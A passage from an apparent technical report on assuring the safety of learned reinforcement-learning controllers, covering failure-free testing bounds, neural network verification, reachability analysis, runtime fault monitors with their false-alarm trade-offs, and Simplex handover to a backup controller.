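The bound applies only to the mix of missions in the test. Suppose the delivery vehicle never fails on dry floors but fails on one wet-floor mission in 50. If 1% of the test missions have wet floors, the failure rate in testing is one in 5,000, and the vehicle has a 55% chance of completing 2,995 missions without a failure. If 10% of the missions in the real warehouse have wet floors, the real failure rate is one in 500, twice the limit. If the simulator has no wet floors at all, testing in it will never reveal the problem.

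The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 simulated missions use only 20 floor plans, they may contain little more information than 20 missions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor has any doubt about independence, a very long run without failures eventually undermines confidence in the reliability bound. Such a run could mean that failures are rare, or that correlated tests keep repeating the same success. In the same analysis, a few isolated failures allow confidence to keep growing with further testing, presumably because they make it less likely that the outcomes are strongly correlated.

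### Searching for rare failures

Testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur gives more information per mission. If the team has good grounds to regard dry floors as harmless, and 10% of real missions have wet floors, it only has to show that the failure rate on wet floors is below 1%. That takes 299 wet-floor missions. When the test mixes many conditions, the team can correct for the distortion by weighting each failure:

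$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{u(x_i)}{g(x_i)} .$$

Here $I_i$ is 1 if mission $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, $u(x_i)$ is the probability of that mission's conditions in real use, and $g(x_i)$ is their probability in the test. If wet floors are ten times as common in the test as in real use, a failure on a wet floor counts as a tenth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, requires the team to know how common each condition is in real use. It also works badly if some dangerous conditions rarely appear in the test.

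A search is more efficient if the team only wants to know whether a failure exists. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) studied a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, the system advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Its 45 small neural networks copy a table that engineers computed by dynamic programming, so they did not come from RL, but they act in a loop as a learned controller does. Bak and Tran assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory instantly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier states and advisories could have led to them, and usually found a real failure in less than a minute.

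They compared this with random simulation. In 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude, random simulation found 17 failures on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, it found an average of only 0.07, so about 93% of such batches would contain no failures. A batch with no failures would correctly show that failures are rarer than two in a million, but the system can still steer an aircraft into a collision. In one case, it turned back an aircraft that was already moving clear of the intruder's path. Random testing was also misleading about which speeds were dangerous. In 150 million encounters at different altitudes, all the failures involved an aircraft flying slower than 343 feet per second, whereas the search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

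A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. It does not give a failure rate, as random trials do, and it may have missed failures unless it was exhaustive.

### A Bayesian rule for approving a landing controller

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, use test results to decide whether to approve a controller for deployment. Their controllers land a simulated craft in two dimensions, with random starting conditions and disturbances. A landing counts as safe only if the position, speeds and pitch angle are within limits and both legs touch the ground. The chance of a safe landing must be at least 95%, so the probability of an unsafe landing, $p$, must be at most 0.05.

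They start from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ landings with $k$ failures, the probability that the controller meets the requirement is

$$q=1-\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n+1}{j}\,0.05^{\,j}\,0.95^{\,n+1-j}.$$

The rule approves the controller if $q$ is at least 0.95, rejects it if $q$ is at most 0.05, and otherwise requires another landing. It can approve or reject only from the 30th landing onward, and testing stops at the 100th. Jiang and Yang applied it to ten versions of a controller trained with PPO and two trained with SAC, another common RL algorithm. The table shows six of the twelve.

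| Controller and training steps | Safe landings | Probability of meeting the requirement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1 million | 41.3% | 0.0000 | Reject |
| PPO, 7 million | 94.1% | 0.2415 | Continue |
| PPO, 9 million | 88.9% | 0.0046 | Reject |
| PPO, 10 million | 95.7% | 0.5729 | Continue |
| SAC, 1 million | 88.0% | 0.0016 | Reject |
| SAC, 2 million | 99.0% | 0.9645 | Approve |

The PPO controller trained for 10 million steps shows why the rule is useful. Its success rate is above 95%, so it would pass a simple comparison, but the probability that it meets the requirement is only 57%. More training did not steadily improve the controllers, since the version trained for 9 million steps landed safely less often than the one trained for 7 million.

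Jiang and Yang report that the approved controller passed at landing 74, which does not follow from their stated rule. Under that rule, $q$ reaches 0.95 at landing 58 if there are no failures, or at landing 92 if there is one failure before then. The printed value of 0.9645 corresponds to 99 safe landings out of 100, so the approval itself is consistent with the rule.

Those two stopping points also determine the chance of a wrong decision. A controller with a true success rate of exactly 95% has about an 8% chance of approval within 100 landings. One with a rate of 97%, which exceeds the requirement, has only a 28% chance, so the rule rejects many good controllers or reaches no decision on them. If a team tests twelve versions that are all exactly at the limit, the chance that the rule approves at least one is about 62%, so an assessor needs to know how many versions the team tried.

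A 95% success rate still allows one unsafe landing in 20, which no passenger service would accept. With a target of 99.9%, the same rule would require 2,994 landings without a failure, almost exactly the number from the simple bound. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that their result holds only for the conditions they simulated and that their landing model is much simpler than a real aircraft.

### Proving that one decision is safe

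In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish step-wise verification, which checks a single decision, from multi-step verification, which follows the policy and its environment over time. A step-wise check takes the network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of unsafe outputs $Y$. The policy passes if no input $x$ in $X$ gives an output $f(x)$ in $Y$. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and its network scores the actions forward, left and right. $X$ contains every sensor reading close to the true one, to allow for noise, and $Y$ contains every output in which forward has the highest score.

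Some solvers translate the network into logical or numerical constraints and look for an input that satisfies all of them. If one exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample. However, the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Other tools pass the whole set $X$ through the network at once and compute a set $R$ that is guaranteed to contain every possible output. For example, suppose the input $x$ is between 0 and 1, and a tiny network computes $h_1=\max(0,x+1)$ and $h_2=\max(0,x)$ and outputs the speed $h_1-h_2$. Any speed above 1.5 is unsafe. The true output is always exactly 1, but a simple tool that treats the two values separately computes a range of 1 to 2 for $h_1$ and 0 to 1 for $h_2$, which gives a range of 0 to 2 for the speed.

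This range overlaps the unsafe speeds, although the network is safe. The tool can split the inputs in half and check each half separately. It finds speeds between 0.5 and 1.5 both for $x$ from 0 to 0.5 and for $x$ from 0.5 to 1. This range contains no unsafe speeds, so the tool has proved the network safe. Tools can repeat such splits automatically using a procedure called branch and bound.

The computed set $R$ is an over-approximation, so comparing it with the unsafe set has three possible outcomes. If $R$ does not overlap the unsafe set, the policy is safe for every input in $X$. If $R$ lies entirely inside the unsafe set, every input in $X$ leads to an unsafe output. If $R$ overlaps the unsafe set only partly, the result is inconclusive, and the tool has to split the inputs further or find an actual counterexample. Under the survey's formal definition, this check reports a violation only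 when $R$ lies entirely inside the unsafe set. A team that treated every other result as safe would approve policies that are unsafe for some inputs.

Step-wise tools can handle large networks. In the 2025 competition for such tools, the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each network in the aircraft collision avoidance system has only about 13,000. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier, and the properties to prove concerned small changes to the pixels of its input images. A tool that succeeds on such a network may still be unable to prove other properties a safety team might need.

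Verification tools can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. Bak and Tran note that rounding errors in computer arithmetic can invalidate some tools' proofs, so a safety case that relies on such a proof also needs evidence that the tool is reliable.

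### Mapping the unsafe inputs

A counterexample shows one input on which the policy fails. Enumeration methods try to find every such input, which helps developers see where to collect more training data and where the controller may need a backup. Exact enumeration is even harder than finding a single counterexample. For one aircraft collision avoidance policy, the exact method in the survey took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method called PREMAP found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, and RF-ProVe, which uses random sampling, found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. On a harder task, in which an aircraft rejoins a formation, PREMAP found 78.7% in 656 seconds and RF-ProVe found 90.1% in 66 seconds.

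These maps are useful for fixing a policy, but they miss 10% or 20% of the unsafe inputs, so a team can't treat the unmarked inputs as safe. To do that, the team needs a map guaranteed to include every unsafe input, even if it also marks some safe ones. The size of the unsafe region also doesn't measure the failure rate, because the policy may spend most of its time in a tiny unsafe region or never enter a large one.

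### Proving that the whole loop is safe

A policy can pass every check on single decisions and still cause an accident. Suppose the team proves that the delivery vehicle always brakes when an obstacle is less than half a metre away. If the vehicle is travelling at 2 metres per second and needs a metre to stop, it still hits the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second. Similarly, a policy that never chooses forward when an obstacle is ahead could alternate between left and right. Each choice is acceptable, but the vehicle still drives roughly straight into the obstacle.

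Bak and Tran found a similar failure in the collision avoidance system. A few seconds before a collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder had barely moved relative to the aircraft. Researchers had already checked many single decisions of such networks, such as advising a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) concludes that a safety guarantee must also include the system's dynamics.

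Multi-step verification does this by computing reachable states, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines as all the states that the closed loop can be in at a given time, from any permitted starting state. If the dynamics $F$ give the next state for each state and action, the reachable sets are

$$R_{t+1}=\{F(s,\pi(s)) : s\in R_t\},$$

where $R_0$ is the set of starting states and $\pi$ is the policy. The system is safe for $T$ steps if none of the sets $R_0,\dots,R_T$ contains an unsafe state. In practice, the tool computes an over-approximation at each step and uses it as the starting set for the next, so the errors multiply. If every step made the set 5% too wide, it would be 7 times too wide after 40 steps and more than 130 times after 100. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools often suffered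 from large errors of this kind.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four current tools on 12 systems whose equations of motion were given. The controllers had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and the proofs covered between 0.4 and 40 seconds of operation. The table shows three of the tools' results and computing times on some of the systems.

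| System | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 5 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Four-rotor drone | 5 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Inconclusive |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard RL | 6 s | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| The same robot, robust training | 6 s | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
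| Docking spacecraft, RL | 40 s | Inconclusive | No result | Inconclusive |

The two robot controllers show that training affects how easy a policy is to verify. Developers trained the robust controller on sets of nearby states instead of single states, which cut CORA's proof time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds.

The spacecraft's speed limit falls as it nears its target. Simulations suggest that the spacecraft always stays within the limit, but no tool has yet proved it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit's curved shape. The starting states probably contribute too, because the fastest permitted start is only about 2% below the limit, so even a slight overestimate of the spacecraft's speed exceeds it. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting velocities was halved. Verifying the controller that balances a pole on a cart was also difficult, because it makes 500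 decisions in the 10 seconds covered. CORA succeeded only when each starting range was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

The delivery vehicle takes 48 sensor readings as inputs, four times as many as any controller in the competition. For systems like this, a team can divide the states into a finite number of groups and have software check the resulting model exhaustively, as Imrie and colleagues do. Bak and Tran also avoided the usual limit on time, because their aircraft move in a simple way and their method runs the networks without having to analyse them. They proved that no collision is possible when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes, but it applies only if the operator flies a version of the system that rounds its inputs to fixed steps.

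Tsai and colleagues' proof for the four-rotor drone holds for any length of time because it does not follow the system step by step. But someone has to find a suitable measure of error, and if a neural network learns that measure from data, the team has to verify the network as well.

A failed proof attempt can still guide improvements. The framework in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) alternates between training and verification and searches for the strictest requirement that the current policy meets. For instance, if the output must stay above 0, the search may find that it stays above −5 at first and above −2 after more training. Developers can then see how far the policy is from meeting the requirement, which they could not learn from the failure alone. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*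 (2026) instead uses the reachable sets to identify which outputs of a finished network have to change.

Developers can repeat a proof as often as they like during training, because a successful proof covers every case in its range. But once they have retrained a policy on the test missions it failed, its success on those missions is weak evidence that it will succeed on others, so they need new missions for the final evaluation.

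### What the evidence assumes about the real system

| Evidence | Assumption about the dynamics | Assumption about the sensors | Current scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-free trials | Test missions have the same mix of conditions as real ones | Test sensors behave like real ones | Any network, but only moderate targets if the missions are real |
| Proof of one decision | None, because the check leaves out the environment | Errors stay within a stated range | Competition networks of up to 138 million parameters |
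| Map of unsafe inputs | None, for the same reason | Errors stay within a stated range | Small policies with few inputs |
| Proof of the whole loop | The equations of motion are known, with at most limited errors | Readings are exact or their errors are limited | In the 2026 competition, up to 1,000 neurons and 40 seconds |

Small changes in these assumptions can reverse a result. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a controller keeps a pendulum within its limits, but a fourth, immrax, showed that the same controller fails. The controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds in the three proofs, but continuously in immrax's analysis. Results also reversed for a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. For one starting speed, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe if the pilot always responds with a middling acceleration, but found a collision if the pilot responds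 in the worst permitted way.

The assumed limits on sensor errors are often the least realistic part of a proof. A limit of a few centimetres covers ordinary noise in a distance sensor but not a failure to detect a glass door. For a camera, small changes to every pixel are easy to define mathematically but bear little resemblance to the effects of fog or a dirty lens.

The simulation-to-reality gap therefore limits tests and proofs alike. Three thousand simulated missions without a failure support a claim about the simulator, and a proof supports a claim about its equations. A team can narrow the gap by adding an error term to the dynamics:

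$$s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t)+w_t,\qquad |w_t|\le\delta .$$

A proof that allows for every model error up to $\delta$ also holds for a real vehicle that never differs from the model by more than $\delta$. A larger $\delta$ covers more real behaviour but makes the reachable sets grow faster, until the tool can no longer prove anything.

The team then has to test the real vehicle to find out whether $\delta$ is large enough. If the error stays below $\delta$ in 2,995 representative missions, the team can say with 95% confidence that it exceeds $\delta$ in at most one mission in a thousand. This bound is no stronger than the one from counting collisions, but the size of the error also shows how close each mission came to the limit. A runtime monitor can keep measuring the error once the vehicle is in service.

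## Monitoring a controller for signs of approaching danger

Developers test a controller and prove properties of it before it enters service, under conditions they choose. Once the controller is in use, a runtime monitor can track the system and signal when it is about to violate an assumption or safety limit. The monitor's designers have to decide what to measure and how to balance early warnings against false alarms.

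### Lagging and leading indicators

A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as collisions per thousand missions. A leading indicator shows that a safety assumption is weakening before harm occurs. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), which discusses a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, gives road collisions as a lagging indicator and the number of pedestrians that one sensor failed to detect as a leading one. A single missed detection may do no harm if another sensor detects the pedestrian, but a rising count means the car depends more on its other sensors.

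Accident counts respond slowly to changes in risk. Suppose worn brakes double the delivery vehicle's collision rate from one to two per 1,000 missions. Over the next 1,000 missions the operator should expect two collisions, but a vehicle with good brakes would also have two or more in about 26% of such periods. The operator could notice the wear much sooner by measuring the braking distance at every stop. To give a rate, accident counts also need a denominator. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the automated taxi company Waymo point out that public US crash reports for automated cars lack the miles travelled, so nobody can calculate a rate from them alone.

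A leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm. Frequent hard braking, for example, may mean that a vehicle often gets into dangerous situations or that it responds well to them. The transport research organisation TRL, in *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, recommends that regulators combine leading and lagging indicators. Accident records can then show, over time, whether the leading indicators predicted harm.

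In Bragg and Habli's safety argument, leading indicators help support the claim that the system can reach a fail-safe state. The vehicle can stop safely only if something detects the problem while there is still room to stop.

### Four kinds of runtime monitor

| Monitor | Input | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit check | Sensor readings and commands | Compare each value with a fixed range | Within or outside the range |
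| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Current state, or the last state, action and resulting state | Measure the distance from normal data, or the error of a prediction | Unfamiliarity score, with an alarm above a threshold |
| Disagreement among models | Current state and action | Predict the next state with several models and measure the spread | Disagreement score, with an alarm above a threshold |
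| Prediction of rule violations | Current state, expected actions and a written rule | Predict the next few moments, allow for error and check the rule | Margin by which the rule will hold, with an alarm at zero or below |

Limit checks are the easiest to justify because an engineer can trace each limit to a hazard. But checking one quantity at a time misses dangerous combinations. A vehicle can safely drive fast in an open space or pass close to an obstacle slowly, but passing close to an obstacle at high speed is dangerous.

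Detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution detectors, can take such combinations into account. A simple one uses the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$z=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $x$ is the current state, $\mu$ is the average state in normal runs, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the quantities vary together. Suppose the vehicle usually drives faster when it has more room, with a correlation of 0.8 between speed and clearance. If both are two standard deviations above average, the score is 4.4. If the speed is the same but the clearance is two standard deviations below average, the score is 40. Separate limits at three standard deviations would accept both states.

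Other detectors predict the next state from the current state and action, then compare the prediction with the actual next state. On a wet floor, the vehicle's speed and clearance may both look normal when it starts to brake, but it slows down less than the detector predicted.

Disagreement among models works differently. Developers train several models on different samples of the same data, so the models tend to agree where data were plentiful and diverge where they were scarce. If $M$ models predict next states $\hat s^{(1)},\dots,\hat s^{(M)}$ with average $\bar s$, the score is

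$$z=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl\|\hat s^{(m)}-\bar s\bigr\|^2 .$$

If three models predict clearances of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 metres, the score is about 0.0003. If they predict 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 metres, the average is the same but the score is about 0.087. The calculation never uses the actual next state, so the score can be low on the wet floor even if all the models wrongly predict that the vehicle will slow down normally.

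Experiments are consistent with this weakness. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks with faults such as noisy sensors and stuck actuators. The detector based on disagreement between models raised an alarm an average of 27 steps after a fault began, compared with 12 steps for the one based on a single model's prediction error.

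### Predicting that a rule will be broken

To predict a violation, a monitor needs a rule that software can check. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about how measured quantities change over time. Its operator $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually", each within a stated interval. A rule that the delivery vehicle must keep at least half a metre of clearance $d_t$ for the next three steps is

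$$\varphi=\mathbf{G}_{[1,3]}\,(d_t\ge 0.5),\qquad \rho=\min_{t=1,2,3}\,(d_t-0.5).$$

The robustness $\rho$ is the smallest margin by which the rule holds, and a negative value means a violation. If the rule requires at least 0.50 metres of clearance and the monitor predicts clearances of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.62 metres, the robustness is 0.12 metres and the vehicle appears safe.

The predictions may be wrong, however. Conformal prediction uses past errors to decide how much to allow for this. Suppose the team makes one three-step prediction in each of 19 test runs and records the largest of the three errors. It sorts the 19 results and finds that the 18th smallest is 0.15 metres. If a new run is comparable to the test runs, its largest error is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no greater than 0.15 metres is therefore at least 18 in 20,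 or 90%. In general, with $n$ test runs and an accepted failure probability $\delta$, the team uses the error at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil .$$

Subtracting 0.15 from each predicted clearance leaves 0.75, 0.60 and 0.47 metres. The worst-case robustness is −0.03, so the monitor raises an alarm.

This method works for any distribution of errors, but only if the new run is interchangeable with the test runs. A run on a wet floor breaks that condition if all the tests were on dry floors. The 90% applies to a single prediction in a new run, so a monitor that makes hundreds of predictions per run will exceed its error margin in some of them.

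While the system runs, a monitor can also calculate which states are reachable in the next few moments. Verification tools do a similar calculation before the system runs, but look further ahead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an RL controller with such a monitor. This approach needs a trustworthy model of the dynamics instead of representative test runs.

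### A simulated F-16 study

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) combined STL and conformal prediction in a simulated F-16 fighter. The task was much simpler than flying the whole aircraft. A policy trained with PPO set the throttle ten times a second for 60 seconds, and only the airspeed and engine power could change. The STL rule required the airspeed to stay close to its commanded value at the end of the run, which under normal conditions meant within 5% for the last ten seconds.

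The monitor predicted the next airspeed with a linear formula and repeated the prediction six times to look 0.6 seconds ahead. When it predicted a violation, the software changed the throttle, so the experiment tested the monitor and the correction together. Beirami and Islam compared this system with the policy alone and with a simple limit on how fast the throttle could move. They call this limit an STL shield, although the version they describe does not check the rule.

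They flew 20 runs with each controller at four levels of difficulty. The hardest level combined different aerodynamics, a limited throttle, noisy and delayed signals, and a sudden change in the commanded speed. The rule also became stricter at each level.

| Conditions | Permitted error and period | Policy alone | With throttle-rate limit | With conformal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5%, last 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
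| Mild disturbance | 4%, last 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate disturbance | 3%, last 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong disturbance | 2%, last 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The percentages are the shares of runs that satisfied the rule. The extra caution made the aircraft slower to respond. After a change in commanded speed from 500 to 450 feet per second, the aircraft settled in 2.3 seconds with the policy alone, 4.7 with the rate limit and 6.3 with the conformal monitor.

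The experiment does not support Beirami and Islam's conclusion that the monitor provides "a strong probabilistic safety guarantee under distribution shift". They set $\delta$ to 0.30, so even in familiar conditions the actual airspeed may fall outside the predicted range 30% of the time. If errors at successive steps were independent, the airspeed would stay within range at all six steps only about 12% of the time. They also calibrated the monitor in normal conditions, so the conformal guarantee does not extend to the disturbed ones.

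The 95% is therefore an experimental result, based on only 20 runs. With one violation in 20, the true violation rate could be as high as about 22% at 95% confidence. The improvement over the policy alone is probably real. The improvement over the simple rate limit is four runs, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The rule also measures accuracy more than danger, since an aircraft 3% away from its commanded speed is not necessarily unsafe.

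### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose danger is present in one time step in 10,000, and the monitor raises an alarm in 99% of dangerous steps and 1% of safe ones. A million steps include 100 dangerous ones, of which the monitor catches 99. They also include 999,900 safe ones, in which it raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is

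$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx 0.98\% .$$

Catching every dangerous step would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about one safe step in 10,000. Requiring two alarms in a row would achieve this if false alarms were independent and danger lasted at least two steps. In practice, successive readings are similar, so one false alarm often follows another.

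Current detectors are far from that target. When Mittag and colleagues set the thresholds to catch 95% of the steps after a fault began, their best detector also raised alarms in 12.8% of normal steps. If faulty steps were as rare as the dangerous ones in the example, only about one alarm in 1,350 would be true. An operator who has to check so many false alarms will probably start to ignore them, and a vehicle that stops for each one will make very few deliveries.

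Counting false alarms per run is more useful to operators. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robot controllers by applying conformal prediction to successful runs. This sets an alarm threshold that changes over the course of a run, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs will trigger an alarm. If that share is 5%, a warehouse with 200 successful deliveries a day could still expect up to ten false alarms a day. The method does not limit missed failures, because it sets the threshold without any failed runs.

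In *RAPT* (2026), Munn, Tidd and colleagues kept false alarms low on a real humanoid robot. The robot takes 50 readings a second, so a ten-minute run has 30,000 chances for a false alarm. They trained a model of normal motion in simulation, then set its thresholds with three one-minute runs on the robot. A sensor channel triggers an alarm only if its score exceeds the highest normal value by five standard deviations. A separate threshold applies to the average score across all channels.

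Munn and colleagues' model detected 54 of 63 runs with faults such as pushes, extra loads and motor failures. Adding simple limit checks raised this to 56. There was one false alarm in 15 normal runs, which is encouraging, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as about 28% at 95% confidence. They describe their system as a monitor and not a formal safety guarantee, and note that stricter thresholds can delay alarms or cause the system to miss faults.

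### Leaving enough time to react

A correct alarm can still come too late. Early research mostly tested whether detectors could recognise a change. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, altered the physics of simulated tasks or corrupted the agent's observations. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) asked instead whether the alarms could have prevented harm.

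They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 runs under the training conditions. They then made the box larger, made it 20 times as heavy, placed it near the edge of the table, made it slide or replaced it with a sphere. They counted a run as dangerous if the object fell on the floor or dropped more than ten centimetres onto the table.

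For each dangerous run, they worked backwards to find the last moment at which freezing the arm would have prevented the fall. On average, this moment came 10 to 20 steps before the fall, depending on the change. Freezing the arm could not have prevented every fall. With the sliding box, it would have prevented only 27 of the 68 falls, whenever it was done, presumably because the box kept moving.

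The three detectors tested had an average AUROC of 0.89 to 0.90. AUROC, the usual measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen step from a changed environment scores higher than one from a normal environment, so a useless detector scores 0.5. Despite their high scores, the detectors gave a timely warning in only 52% to 65% of the cases where one could have helped, and their false-positive rates were 81% to 85%. The heavy box was especially difficult because the observations did not include its weight. A detector that compared single states with past ones gave timely warnings for only 10% of the preventable falls, while one that predicted the motion did so for 43%.

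Newer studies measure delay more carefully. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. The detector with the best AUROC, 0.874, took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score seen in normal validation data, so it rarely gave false alarms but often reacted near the end of the run or not at all. The fastest detector took 49 steps.

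Some apparent detection had nothing to do with faults. Scores often drift as a run goes on, so comparing later steps with earlier ones can make a poor detector look good. Comparing faulty and normal runs at the same point in each run lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

In the later comparison of 15 detectors, the best average delay was about 11 steps. Averaging scores over 20 steps improved the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for faults of medium severity, but increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. These delays run from the start of a fault, so they do not show whether time remained to prevent harm.

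Whether a delay is acceptable depends on the machine. Suppose the delivery vehicle makes ten decisions a second and travels at 2 metres per second. It covers 2.2 metres during a delay of 11 steps and needs another metre to brake on a dry floor. It must therefore be at least 3.2 metres from the obstacle when the fault begins, or 4.2 metres if a wet floor doubles the braking distance. The F-16 monitor's 0.6-second prediction is also short for a system that takes at least 2.3 seconds to settle at a new speed.

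### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

In many of the robot-arm study's false alarms, conditions were indeed unfamiliar but happened to be harmless. Of the 500 runs with changed conditions, 302 had no dangerous fall. When the box started near the edge of the table, the arm still succeeded in 89 of 100 runs. Haider and colleagues conclude that such detection is overly sensitive and "not very specific". A policy that generalises well makes the problem worse, because it can handle more of the situations that the detector flags as unfamiliar.

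Dangerous situations can also be familiar. Hodge and colleagues point out that a model can make errors in situations its training data cover, for instance if it never properly learned a traffic sign that appeared in the data. They criticise researchers who treat "familiar" as "safe", and note that a system that fails 1% of the time can still cause serious hazards.

Developers of RL systems often define normal behaviour by running the trained policy, so an anomaly detector can learn to treat the policy's faults as normal. For example, if a delivery vehicle has learned to make every trip in reverse, a detector trained on those trips will not flag reversing. A limit check on the direction of travel would catch it immediately, but only if someone had already identified reversing as a hazard.

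Some faults also produce familiar readings. A delayed sensor, for example, reports a state that was normal half a second ago. In the two tasks where Mittag and colleagues could test delayed observations, the best detector in their later study scored only about 0.68. A timestamp on each reading would reveal this fault more directly, which is a good reason to combine learned detectors with simple checks.

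### Faults shared by the monitor and the controller

A monitor adds little protection if the same fault affects both it and the controller. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error in one mission in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of such errors. If the misses are independent of the cause, about one mission in 100,000 has an undetected error. Now suppose that 10% of the errors come from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor, while it still misses 1% of the rest. The rate becomes

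$$0.001\times(0.10+0.90\times 0.01)\approx 0.00011,$$

or about 11 missions in 100,000. A better detection algorithm would hardly reduce this figure, because most of the remaining risk comes from the shared sensor. An independent bumper switch or a second type of distance sensor would help more.

Shared data can have the same effect as shared hardware. A monitor trained in the controller's simulator may inherit the simulator's mistakes about the real world. In Munn and colleagues' method, setting thresholds from runs on the real robot can reduce false alarms, but any fault already present during those runs then counts as normal. Setting the thresholds in simulation instead makes differences between simulation and reality visible. A team could use thresholds from simulation to check a new robot for such differences, then switch to thresholds from real runs after correcting the faults.

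A monitor also has to handle the loss of its inputs. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that components report an "unknown" or degraded status when observations are missing or their assumptions no longer hold. The delivery vehicle's monitor should therefore never treat a blank distance reading as a clear path. The team can test this by disconnecting, delaying and freezing each shared sensor in turn, and recording whether the monitor still raises an alarm while the vehicle has room to stop.

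## Handing over to a backup controller

A monitor can only raise an alarm, so something else has to bring the machine to safety. This is often a backup controller, which is simpler and better understood than the learned one. The usual design for the handover is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on machines where a mistake could be dangerous. It suits learned controllers because its safety guarantee does not depend on how they work.

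### The switching rule

A Simplex system has a learned controller, a backup controller and a decision module. The learned controller normally runs the machine. The backup is usually slower or less capable, but engineers can prove what it will do. The decision module switches control between the two.

To make that choice, the module must identify which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system within those limits from that state onward. A vehicle moving at full speed towards a wall ten centimetres away is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

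In each control period, the system goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts where that command would take the system during the period.
3. If the system would stay within its limits and end the period in a recoverable state, the machine carries out the command.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while the present state is still recoverable.

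*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) states that a system stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state and follows this rule. Every command the module accepts leads to another recoverable state, and if the module rejects a command, the backup keeps the system safe from its current state.

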